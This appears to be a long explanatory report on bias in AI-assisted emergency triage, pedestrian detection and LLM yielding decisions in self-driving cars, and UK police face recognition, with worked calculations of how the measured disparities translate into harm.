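### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | Detail changed | Answer scored | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Race, income, housing and other labels | Triage, tests, treatment, mental health assessment | Slightly more urgent triage for Black patients and several other groups; large changes in mental health advice |
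| Young and Matthews | Sex and first name | Triage level from 1 to 5 | Women rated less urgent by two of five models |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Visit history, psychiatric history, race and others | Which of two patients goes first | Harm from stigmatizing details, no consistent harm from race |
| Huang and colleagues | Tone of the notes | Treatment | Less intensive care from all nine models |

The table's two findings on race are compatible, although race appears to matter in one study and not in the other. Jarrett and colleagues counted flips away from patients who later deteriorated. If the word "Black" makes a model rate a patient as slightly more urgent, adding it to a deteriorating patient's record would help that patient, so they would not have counted the change as harm.

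The size of an effect also depends on how the model has to answer. A slight influence may change which of two similar patients the model chooses, but it probably won't change whether the model labels a patient with a stroke "urgent" or "non-urgent". Flip rates from different tests are therefore not comparable, even when the researchers changed the same word.

Results also differ between models. In one study, given the same cases, one model favoured men and another did not. Omar and colleagues used models available in September 2024, such as GPT-4o, and most of the models in the later studies now have successors. A hospital therefore needs to test the version it will use, with its own instructions to the model.

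### When models work in teams

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, hoping the copies will correct each other's errors. As with other barriers, this works only if the copies make different errors.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this on 120 real emergency cases, using teams of five copies of the same model. The copies answered separately, then revised their answers in two rounds of discussion, and a final call to the model combined the answers into one decision. The researchers tested five models and four communication patterns: every copy read all the others' answers, each read only its neighbours' answers in a ring, each read only the previous copy's answer in a chain, or all communication went through one central copy.

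In all 20 combinations, the team triaged the Black version of a patient as more urgent than the White version, by an average of 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. The largest gap came from a team of Mistral models that each read all the others' answers. Over three runs of the 120 cases, this team rated the Black version as more urgent 35 times and the White version 10 times. The net difference of 25 in 360 comparisons works out to 0.069 levels if the two ratings differed by one level each time.

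These gaps are small. Where the researchers had a recorded triage level for comparison, the teams' answers were off by an average of 0.7 to 1.0 levels, more than ten times the largest racial gap. The 20 combinations also share the same five models and 120 patients, so they are not independent tests. Still, each combination ran three times, and 57 of the 60 runs favoured the Black version while the other 3 showed no gap, a pattern that a consistent lean explains better than chance.

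Wang and colleagues tried removing the patient's race from the text for the final step and, in a separate test, telling the model at that step to ignore demographics. Neither change moved any gap by more than about 0.02 levels or reduced the gaps consistently. By the final step, the five members had already seen the patient's race and chosen the triage levels that this step combined. Warning every member about bias as well made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

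Giving each member a different version of the patient, described as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated, and then having the members discuss the case as usual reduced the gap by 67 to 94 percent when everyone read everyone else's answers. The method failed in the chain, where members never saw all the other answers, and the gap grew in three of the five models.

A team that receives all the versions at once makes only one decision, which can't differ by race. The researchers therefore measured the gap that remained after the last round of discussion between the member that saw the Black version and the one that saw the White version, and compared it with the gap in an ordinary team's final decisions. The 67 to 94 percent figure shows that discussion brought those two members closer together. It does not measure a remaining difference in the care of Black and White patients.

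A simpler repair is to remove the patient's race from what every member reads. This leaves no gap, again by construction, and in the study it reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Wang and colleagues argue that mixed versions would still be useful where other details reveal a patient's race. That is plausible, but someone would have to write convincing versions of those details too, and the experiment changed only the word that stated the race.

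The researchers propose a cross-version audit, in which the tester runs the whole system once for each version of the same patient and compares the final decisions. Checking one version at a time would not reveal bias, because a triage level of 2 for a Black patient and a level of 3 for a White patient can each look reasonable on its own. The models' explanations don't reveal it either. The researchers collected 1,983 written explanations from pairs in which the decisions differed, and none mentioned race.

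The audit has to cover the whole team because testing its members separately can give misleading results. The communication method that produced the largest gap differed between models, so a hospital could not have predicted it by testing a model on its own.

### When one patient moves up the queue

More urgent triage for Black patients may sound harmless, or even welcome. In an emergency department, though, moving one patient up moves others down.

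Suppose one doctor sees a patient every 15 minutes and six people are waiting at level 3. A new patient arrives whom the model would normally put at level 3 too, but it assigns level 2 because the record lists the patient as Black. This patient goes ahead of all six and waits 90 minutes less. Each of the others waits 15 minutes more, which could matter if one of them has unrecognised sepsis.

As with other skewed scores, the danger depends on how many people are waiting and how large the bias is. At the largest gap that Wang and colleagues measured, about 7 in 100 Black patients would move up a triage level. If 30 of every 100 arrivals are Black, about two of those 100 would move up, each delaying a few other patients. On most nights the harm would be small and hard to detect. It would be greater if the bias were larger and people were waiting ten hours.

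Patients rated as more urgent can also be harmed, since unnecessary tests and admissions carry medical risks and costs, as Wang and colleagues point out. But a more urgent rating is sometimes more accurate. Four of their five models were slightly more accurate for the Black versions, because these models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the recorded level, and rating the Black versions as more urgent corrected some of those errors. On that evidence, the White versions got slightly worse triage, which is a reason to fix the models' general tendency to underrate urgency instead of just removing the racial gap.

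These tools over-triage some patients even without bias. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies and projected, from scenarios rather than patient data, that AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits while wrongly escalating 45 to 120 more. If these projections are roughly right and most of the wrongly escalated patients belong to one group, patients outside that group would wait longer because of these errors.

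### Compared with human triage

People who triage patients without a model are often biased too. Young and Matthews cite a matched comparison by Schrader and Lewis (2013), in which African American patients received less urgent triage levels and waited longer than White patients. If nurses underrate the urgency of Black patients' conditions and a model slightly overrates it, using both might bring triage closer to what patients need. But the model's bias depends on a word in the record, so it won't necessarily help the particular patients whom nurses underrate. None of these studies tested the combination.

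Both people and language models can rate women as less urgent than men in identical cases. Guerra-Adames and colleagues used a language model to look for bias in human triage across more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux. According to Young and Matthews, that study found that identical cases received a less urgent level about 2.1 percent more often when the patient was a woman. Young and Matthews call the bias in the models they tested substantially larger, but they are comparing a percentage with ratios. If the French figure means percentage points, Gemini's net tilt of 1.7 points is about the same size and DeepSeek's 4.4 points is about twice as large. Even this comparison is rough, because the cases came from different hospitals.

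Gemini's bias was strongest among women of 65 and over, which does not match what is known about people. An American study from 1999, which Young and Matthews also cite, found that women under 50 who were hospitalised with a heart attack died more than twice as often as men of the same age, and that the gap had disappeared by about 75. Those deaths have many possible causes besides triage. But a tester who assumed that models copy human bias might check only younger women and miss the group where Gemini's bias was strongest.

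Stigmatizing language allows the closest comparison between models and people, because researchers have tested both in similar experiments. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which doctors and trainees, like the models, recommended less aggressive treatment after reading stigmatizing notes. UT Southwestern likewise compares how the models treat frequent visitors with how staff treat patients they label "frequent flyers". A model's bias could affect every patient in every hospital that uses it, far more than the patients one prejudiced nurse sees on a shift. But a hospital can also run ten thousand test cases through a model in a few days, which it could never do with a nurse.

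### A changed word is not a changed patient

Critics can object that counterfactual tests compare texts rather than people. The tests change "male" to "female" and leave the rest of the case the same, but a real woman having a heart attack may describe the pain differently from a man, arrive later or have notes written in another tone. A model could treat both versions of every case identically and still miss more heart attacks in women because it has not learned to recognize their symptoms. Its flip rate would be zero, but comparing miss rates between real men and women would reveal the problem.

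It can also be a mistake to treat every difference between two versions of a case as bias. Sex and age are medically relevant, so the right answer may differ between the versions. If a disease is more common in men, a model that rates the man's chest pain as slightly more urgent could be using the facts correctly. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases with conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian and prostate complaints, but they could not exclude every case in which sex affects the odds of a disease. This objection is weaker for first names, and for race in most emergencies. It also doesn't explain why one model tilted against women with chest pain nine times as often as against men while others showed no consistent tilt, since the models can't all be medically correct.

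Scoring against real outcomes solves only part of the problem, because the outcome belongs to the original patient. Suppose Jarrett and colleagues added "17 visits in the past 12 months" to the record of a patient who had made none, and the model lowered that patient's priority. The test would count this as harmful even if real frequent visitors were less likely to deteriorate, in which case the model would be using a true pattern. The model would be wrong if frequent visitors were just as likely to deteriorate, and researchers can find that out only by following patients who really are frequent visitors.

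A written case also leaves out much of what a triage nurse notices, including how the patient looks, breathes and walks. Young and Matthews accept this, and say their test measures how models rate short texts, not how they would perform triage. The bias that reaches patients could be smaller than the bias they found, because a nurse who sees a woman grey and sweating may overrule a low score. It could also be larger, if the nurse trusts the score without looking at the patient. So the result doesn't support their suggestion that the bias they found is a lower limit on what would happen in richer encounters.

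To find out, a hospital could run the model in shadow mode on its real arrivals and compare how often it underrates women and men who turn out to be seriously ill. It could then compare nurses working with the model against nurses working alone, which Young and Matthews also recommend. Counterfactual tests cost much less than either study, and they can rule out a bad model before a hospital uses it on patients.

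## Missed pedestrians: from detector errors to collisions

A car that brakes automatically has a second or two to act, and usually nobody checks its output in that time, whereas a nurse can look at a patient before acting on a triage score. If the car's pedestrian detector finds some people less reliably than others, those people may be more likely to be hit. Researchers have tested detectors for this difference several times, and the results have changed considerably. They have done much less research on whether it leads to more collisions.

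### What counts as a miss

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in a camera image and gives the box a confidence score. Testers compare these boxes with ones that people drew by hand, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area that the two boxes cover

A pedestrian usually counts as detected if one of the detector's boxes has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box, and as missed otherwise. Suppose the true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap by 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The pedestrian counts as detected under the usual rule but as missed under a stricter one that requires 0.75.

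The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold, the minimum score a detection needs to count. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested a general-purpose detector that missed 6 percent of pedestrians when they counted every box and 62 percent when they counted only boxes with a score of at least 0.75. Testers often leave out people who are far away or mostly hidden, so many published miss rates describe the easier cases.

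### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) began the debate about skin tone with *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They used BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes filmed from cars. Online workers sorted the people in the training images into lighter skin (types 1 to 3 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how easily skin burns) and darker skin (types 4 to 6). Three workers judged each person, and the researchers kept a label if at least two agreed. The researchers labelled the smaller test set themselves. They kept only figures that filled at least 10,000 pixels, because even the same annotator labelled smaller ones inconsistently.

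Eight detectors were scored on average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it draws wrong boxes. At the strict IoU threshold of 0.75, they averaged 67.1 percent for lighter skin and 55.9 percent for darker skin, compared with 92.0 and 91.4 percent at the usual threshold of 0.5. So the detectors found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. A badly placed box could lead a car to misjudge whether someone is in its path, which is a different fault from failing to detect the person.

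The test set included only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that they would need about 4,000, along with 12,000 lighter-skinned people, to confirm a gap of 5 points. At night the gap reversed, but only 15 of the people in the night images had darker skin. Khoshkdahan and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that detectors do worse on darker skin in low light. When Wilson and colleagues gave darker-skinned people three times as much weight in training, the strict score rose for both groups, from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker skin and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter skin.

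A larger study made the news in 2023. *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), a press release from King's College London, reported that eight detectors were just over 7.5 percent more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians than for dark-skinned ones, and almost 20 percent more accurate for adults than for children. A later version of the study, with the same eight detectors, gives a very different result for skin tone.

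| Difference in average miss rate | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned minus light-skinned | 7.52 points | −0.44 points |
| Women minus men | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |
| Children minus adults | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |

These figures are all in percentage points, although the researchers write them as percentages. The minus sign means that the detectors in the later version missed a slightly higher share of light-skinned people (30.1 percent) than of dark-skinned people (29.7 percent).

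The original gap came entirely from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. The later figures in the next table combine the researchers' results for three levels of image contrast.

| Miss rate | First version, light skin | First version, dark skin | Later version, light skin | Later version, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1% | 38.8% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 10.8% | 38.8% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
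| Faster R-CNN | 6.7% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.4% | 3.7% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Four pedestrian-specific detectors, average | 54.1% | 55.8% | 54.1% | 55.8% |

Both versions tested the same people. Each has 3,513 skin-tone labels, as many as Wilson and colleagues collected for their training images, and the miss rates fit the 789 darker-skinned and 2,724 lighter-skinned people in that set. The four detectors designed for pedestrians gave identical results both times. But YOLOX and RetinaNet, which are general-purpose detectors, each missed 306 of the 789 darker-skinned people in the first version and only 30 and 35 in the later one. The researchers must have run or scored the general-purpose detectors differently, and the original gap was probably an artefact of the first method.

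King's College London blamed the gap on training images that contained more light-skinned people. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, added that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems and must be having the same problems. The study did not test any carmaker's system. Its pedestrian-specific detectors missed more than half of the people with skin-tone labels, even though all of those people were large in the image, so these detectors are a poor guide to what a working driverless car can detect.

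The first version also reported that the skin-tone gap widened at night, from 7.1 to 9.7 points. That result came from the same two detectors. On average, the other six missed light-skinned people about 2 points more often at night.

The night-time result for women is more reliable. In the first version, the detectors missed 20 percent of both men and women by day, but 37 percent of men and 40 percent of women at night. All eight detectors missed women at a higher rate than men at night, and the gap averaged about 4 percentage points among the four whose results did not change. The later version still reports a significant gap. Women's smaller average height can't be the whole explanation, because it would matter by day too. Clothing might contribute, but the images aren't enough to tell whether it does.

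### Children

The evidence of a gap is much stronger for children. In the later version of the King's study, the detectors missed about 44 percent of children and 24 percent of adults. All eight detectors did worse on children, and the gap remained when the researchers cut the number of adults to as little as a fifth of the original. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian's age, and a third settled disagreements. The published rates imply that about 590 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children.

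*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), an earlier study with similar results, compared 33 detection methods and found higher miss rates for children in 27 of them, including all of the 24 best. The average gap was 4 percentage points across all the methods and 7 among the best 24. But the test included only 589 people, about 41 of whom (7 percent) were children. One person did all the labelling, and the pictures were not taken from cars. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same few children.

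Children's smaller size probably explains much of the gap. They fill fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, and the King's researchers found that the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes. Brandão suggests that children's more varied movements and their scarcity in training images may also contribute.

A developer who chose the detector with the smallest gap between its miss rates for children and adults could make children less safe. In Brandão's test, the best method overall missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it detected more children than the next-best method did.

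### Pose and hidden legs

Some of the people at higher risk share no demographic trait. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. They calculated each person's pose from 17 marked joints, which let them study far more people than anyone could label by hand. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22 percent of pedestrians on average, and some poses were harder than others:

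| Comparison | Average difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs together, compared with legs apart or bent | 6.8 points higher |
| Straight arms, compared with a bent elbow | 4.9 points higher |
| Side view, compared with front view | 3.0 points higher |
| Side view, compared with back view | 6.3 points higher |
| A lower-body joint hidden, compared with visible | 21.1 points higher |
| An upper-body joint hidden, compared with visible | 12.2 points higher |

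The side view matters most for safety because people crossing in front of a car usually appear side-on. Missing people whose legs are hidden is also dangerous because people often step out from behind parked cars. The pose gaps remained when the researchers looked only at larger figures, so small size does not explain them. Of the detectors tested, a version of Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest gaps.

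These differences suggest that a car's hazard analysis should include cases such as a child walking out from behind a van with only head and shoulders visible.

### Language models that decide whether to stop

Detecting a pedestrian does not help if the car then fails to yield. Some researchers want language models to make driving decisions, hoping that the models' general knowledge will cover situations nobody programmed for. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairYield, a benchmark that tests whether these models stop equally often for different people.

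Their main test is counterfactual, like the triage tests. They wrote descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added a sentence about the pedestrian and asked each model whether to stop. They used the model's most probable answer, which removes most of the randomness that complicated the triage results.

Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 61 percent of pedestrians described as female and 92 percent of those with no stated gender. It stopped for only 10 percent of those described as "paralysed". Llama-3.1 stopped almost every time, though its rate fell to 95 percent for "paralysed" pedestrians. GPT-4o also nearly always stopped, and most of its differences were not significant. The result for "paralysed" is hard to interpret, because a model might infer that a paralysed person can't be about to walk into the road. That inference doesn't explain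 the result for women. Qwen-3 typically stopped only about 70 percent of the time, which would make it unfit to drive even if it treated everyone alike.

The test of models that take images as input is weaker. It uses only scenes in which the model had classified the pedestrian as wanting to cross and the car as needing to stop. The model then decides whether to stop and, separately, predicts the pedestrian's traits. Typical stopping rates ranged from 1 to 30 percent, so the models' decisions regularly contradicted their own classifications. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 percent of people it labeled "fair white" and for none it labeled very dark. However, those people appeared in different scenes, and Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the surroundings may have influenced the answers.

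These results come from still images and text, and mostly from models much smaller than today's best. Human drivers are biased too. Yoldas and colleagues cite an American study in which Black pedestrians waited about 32 percent longer than White pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. One practical safeguard is to remove descriptions of the pedestrian before the model decides. A car that turned images into text first would need such a filter, because when Yoldas and colleagues had a model describe the street scenes, it mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times unprompted.

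### From a missed image to a collision

A car's camera takes many images a second, so a detector that misses someone in one image may find them in the next. The detector needs to find them while the car can still stop.

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and needs 14 metres to stop. Its camera takes ten images a second, and its detector works on people who appear at least 60 pixels tall in the image. A 1.75-metre adult appears that tall at 29 metres, and a 1.1-metre child at 18 metres. The detector therefore gets about 11 images of the adult before the car has to brake, but only about three of the child. Even if its miss rate per image were the same for both, it would have fewer chances to detect the child.

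Now suppose the detector gets five images of each pedestrian and misses 24 percent of adults and 44 percent of children in each image, roughly as in the King's study. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing an adult in all five images is 0.24<sup>5</sup>, or 0.08 percent. For a child it is 0.44<sup>5</sup>, or 1.6 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than 2, but a child is now about 21 times as likely as an adult to be missed, up from 1.8 times with a single image.

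Misses in successive images are unlikely to be independent, because the images are nearly the same. Someone in a dark coat on a dark street will still be wearing the coat a tenth of a second later. A simple way to include this is to assume that the detector never finds a share *c* of pedestrians and misses everyone else independently at a rate *q*:

chance of a miss in all *n* images = *c* + (1 − *c*) · *q<sup>n</sup>*

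| Share of single-image misses due to people the detector never finds | Adults missed in all five images | Children missed in all five images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 1.6% |
| A tenth | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| Half | 12.0% | 22.1% |
| All | 24% | 44% |

If half of the misses persist in this way, five images only halve the miss rate, and more images hardly help. Going from five images to fifty would lower the miss rate for children from 22.1 to 22.0 percent. The share of misses that persist is unknown for these detectors because the tests scored single images. Researchers could measure it by running a detector on video and counting the people it fails to find while the car can still stop in time.

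The braking rule can also cancel much of the benefit. To avoid unnecessary braking, a carmaker might require a detection in at least three of the five images. Even if misses were independent from one image to the next, the car would then fail to brake for 9 percent of adults and 39 percent of children.

A pedestrian the detector never finds may still escape injury, because the pedestrian may step back or a human driver may brake. These protections could work less well for children, who may be worse at judging a car's speed and harder for a driver to see.

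### What lidar and radar add

Lidar uses its own laser light, so it works in the dark and depends much less than a camera on the contrast between a person and the background. Radar also works in the dark, works well in fog and measures speed directly, but it gives a coarser picture. Either could find the person in the dark coat whom the camera keeps missing. In the example where half of the misses persist, the camera never finds 22 percent of children. If lidar missed one in 20 of those children, the car would overlook about 1 percent of all children.

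Lidar will probably do less to narrow the detection gap for children than gaps caused by darkness. A small body returns fewer laser points and fills fewer pixels, so lidar and camera may miss the same child. Brandão warns that lidar data can also be biased and need their own tests. Neither sensor can detect a child completely hidden behind a parked van.

The benefit also depends on how the car combines its sensors. Suppose a camera misses 20 percent of pedestrians and a lidar independently misses 5 percent. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian will miss 1 percent. A car that brakes only when both detect one will miss 24 percent, more than with the camera alone, but it will brake less often when no one is there.

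### What happens on the road

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, using cars equipped with cameras, lidar and radar. Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that, by the company's count, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been. In June, Waymo (2026) had put the reduction at 82 percent over the first 220 million miles. If that percentage held for all 271 million miles, the cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three instead of 58.

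Pedestrians benefited more than average. Quartz (2026) reported 93 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes over the 220 million miles to March 2026. An earlier Waymo study covering 56.7 million miles found reductions of 92 percent for pedestrians and 82 percent each for cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so its figures include crashes in which a pedestrian ran into the road.

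An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles. An average can hide differences between cities as well as between groups of people, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

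These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers would on the same roads. They provide little evidence about cars that rely on a camera alone, and they don't show whether all pedestrians benefit equally. Waymo's published comparisons divide crashes by severity, city and type of road user, but not by the pedestrian's age, sex or skin tone.

A large average reduction in injuries can occur alongside a large disparity between groups. Suppose human drivers would have injured 90 adult and 10 child pedestrians over the same distance, and Waymo's cars injured seven pedestrians in total. That 93 percent reduction could consist of a 95 percent reduction for adults and only 75 percent for children. Children would be much safer than before, but they would still face 25 percent of their risk with human drivers, compared with 5 percent for adults.

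To measure such a gap, researchers would need the age of each injured pedestrian and a human benchmark for each age group on the same roads. They should be able to get the ages, since Waymo (2025) offers a downloadable list of crashes with the identifiers of the reports it files with the federal road-safety agency, and researchers could try to match these with police records. Skin tone would be harder to get because someone would have to judge it from video, which has the usual problems of labelling.

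The main obstacle is that there are too few crashes. In the example, researchers would expect 0.5 injured children if the reduction were 95 percent and 2.5 if it were 75 percent, and random variation could easily hide that difference. They would need about two and a half times as much driving, or nearly 700 million miles, to have a good chance of telling the two reductions apart.

Waymo could get an answer sooner from its sensor recordings, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. For each pedestrian near a car's path, reviewers could note whether the person was a child and whether the car recognised them in time to stop. If cars recognised adults too late in 1 of 1,000 encounters and children too late in 2 of 1,000, about 23,500 encounters with each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A company with a large fleet could collect that many.

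## False matches: face recognition and the use of force

When a face-recognition program matches a photograph to the wrong person, police may question that person, arrest them by force or put them in jail, even if they were never near the crime.

### How a search produces a suspect

To unlock, a phone makes a one-to-one comparison between the face at the camera and the owner's stored face. To identify an unknown suspect, police run a one-to-many search, which compares a picture of the suspect, called the probe image, with every face in a database. The probe image often comes from a security or doorbell camera. The program gives each stored face a similarity score and returns the highest-scoring ones as a candidate list. Police can limit the length of the list and set a threshold, the minimum score for inclusion.

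If the suspect is in the database, the right face should be at or near the top of the list. If the suspect is not there, every face on the list is wrong. Police usually don't know which kind of search they are running. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the program behind Britain's national police searches, measures the danger with the false positive identification rate (FPIR):

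FPIR = searches for absent people that return a face above the threshold / all searches for absent people

Without a threshold, the rate is 100 percent, because the program always returns its closest faces, however weak the resemblance.

The rate also rises with the size of the database. If each comparison has an independent chance *f* of producing a false match and the database holds *N* faces, then

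FPIR = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about 16 percent of searches for people who are not in a database of 180,000 faces would still return a match. With 19 million faces, almost every such search would. In practice, the rate rises more slowly with database size because some faces resemble many others, so comparisons are not independent.

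A false match harms the lookalike who is wrongly identified, usually someone of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the probe image. The person in the image is not harmed and may even benefit.

### The test of Britain's national system

Police forces across Britain run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They use Cognitec software from 2020, which the company has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

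The National Physical Laboratory's test used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. The laboratory mixed these with about 180,000 real custody photographs, which were divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

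With no threshold, the program put the right face first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A tester who had stopped there would have found a nearly perfect program with no bias. The disparity appeared in the searches for absent people. This table converts the laboratory's rates into false leads, meaning searches that returned at least one wrong face, per 1,000 such searches:

| Person in the probe image | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 |
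|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 0.4 | 24 |
| Asian | 2 | 40 | 186 |
| Black | 6 | 55 | 237 |
| Black men | 0 | 4 | 62 |
| Black women | 12 | 99 | 385 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the program produced no false leads and found 92 percent of the people who were in the database. But it now missed some groups more often than others, finding 98 percent of Asian volunteers, 91 percent of white volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers.

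At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Asian people was 100 times the rate for white people. Members of Parliament have quoted this ratio, but it is much less certain than it sounds. The white rate of 0.04 percent has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) as large as the rate itself, because every false match came from one volunteer, probably in a single search. One more false match could have halved the ratio. There is no doubt that a gap exists, because chance would produce one this large less than once in 1,000 tests.

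The rates in real searches could be higher or lower. The national database is about 100 times as large as the laboratory's, which should increase false matches. But if it contains a smaller share of Black women than the test database, they would have fewer possible lookalikes. The volunteers' pictures were also mostly sharp and well framed, unlike many from security cameras. The laboratory warns that police may need a different threshold for images of different quality.

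Who ends up on the candidate lists also depends on whom the police search for. If searches had the same mix of people as arrests in England and Wales, about 82 percent would be for white people. Applying the laboratory's rates at 0.80 to that mix gives about 6 false leads per 1,000 searches for absent people, and about 70 percent of those leads would come from searches for Asian men. The rate for Asian men, 5.3 percent, is roughly half that for Black women, but police arrest Asian men seven times as often. The laboratory concluded from similar calculations that the mix of probe images can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. The police choose whom to search for, and an unbiased program would not correct that choice.

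### The threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned about the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, who saw documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, give this account in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them little, and the council reversed the order the following month.

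The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a face from 56 percent to 14 percent. The forces had lost three-quarters of their leads, but both figures include wrong matches. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.90 and police pictures were as good as the laboratory's. Every match at that threshold would then be correct, and the program would find 92 percent of the people who are in the database, so a 14 percent return would mean that about 15 percent of searches were for people in it. At the lower threshold, the program would find nearly all of them, and the other 41 percent of searches would return false leads. Raising the threshold would therefore have removed more than 30 false leads for each true lead it removed.

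Police pictures are worse than that, so correct matches often get low scores, and some of the lost leads were surely correct. If all of them were, the higher threshold discarded three in every four correct matches, and the forces had a strong case against it. The police could have estimated how many were correct by sampling the lost leads and counting those that investigators later confirmed. The passages Wilding and Boffey quote from the documents include no such count.

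The police chiefs and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, have refused to disclose the present threshold, but the ministry's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that the program finds a person who is in the database more than 99 percent of the time at the setting police use. In the laboratory, the program found 99.0 percent of such people at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4 percent at 0.85. If the ministry was using those results, the police threshold is about 0.80 or lower, in the range where the gaps are large.

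The data-protection regulator, the ICO, did not know about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that the Home Office and police had not told the ICO earlier, despite regular meetings.

### Human review as the barrier

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions, not the program. A trained operator reviews the candidate matches, and if the operator accepts one, an investigating officer checks it and must find other evidence before acting. The ministry says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances". It also bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate for an inspection, and the police reissued their training and guidance.

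This is a reasonable defence in principle, since a false lead that an officer quickly discards harms nobody. The National Physical Laboratory did not test human review, which was outside the scope of its study. A review that works equally well for everyone reduces the number of injured people without reducing the disparity. Suppose operators and investigators together accept one false lead in ten. At 0.80, they would accept 5.5 false leads per 1,000 searches for absent Black people and 0.04 per 1,000 for absent white people. To lower the first figure to the second, they would have to accept at most about one false lead in 1,400 when the suspect is Black.

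Comparing unfamiliar faces is also harder than it seems, especially when a program has picked out the closest lookalikes from millions of people. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people candidate lists from a passport database and asked whether the person in a photograph was on them. When the photographs showed adults, participants were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specially trained examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate, so good training can help, but a short course and a reminder may not be enough.

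In November 2026, the inspectorate published its findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), which searches using an existing picture. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some acted on a potential match without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Operators also searched with blurred pictures and pictures showing several faces.

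So the barrier exists, but some of the people who are supposed to provide it don't know that they do. The inspectors found over-reliance in a minority of cases, and did not publish the rate at which reviewers reject false matches, either overall or by ethnic group. The Home Office would need that rate to support its defence.

The volume of work makes the review harder. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. That left about 215,000 searches with candidates to check. The inspectorate itself had encouraged this growth in 2025, when it urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

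### Counting the people harmed

Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. DIGIT reported that the police and crime commissioners, elected officials who oversee the forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

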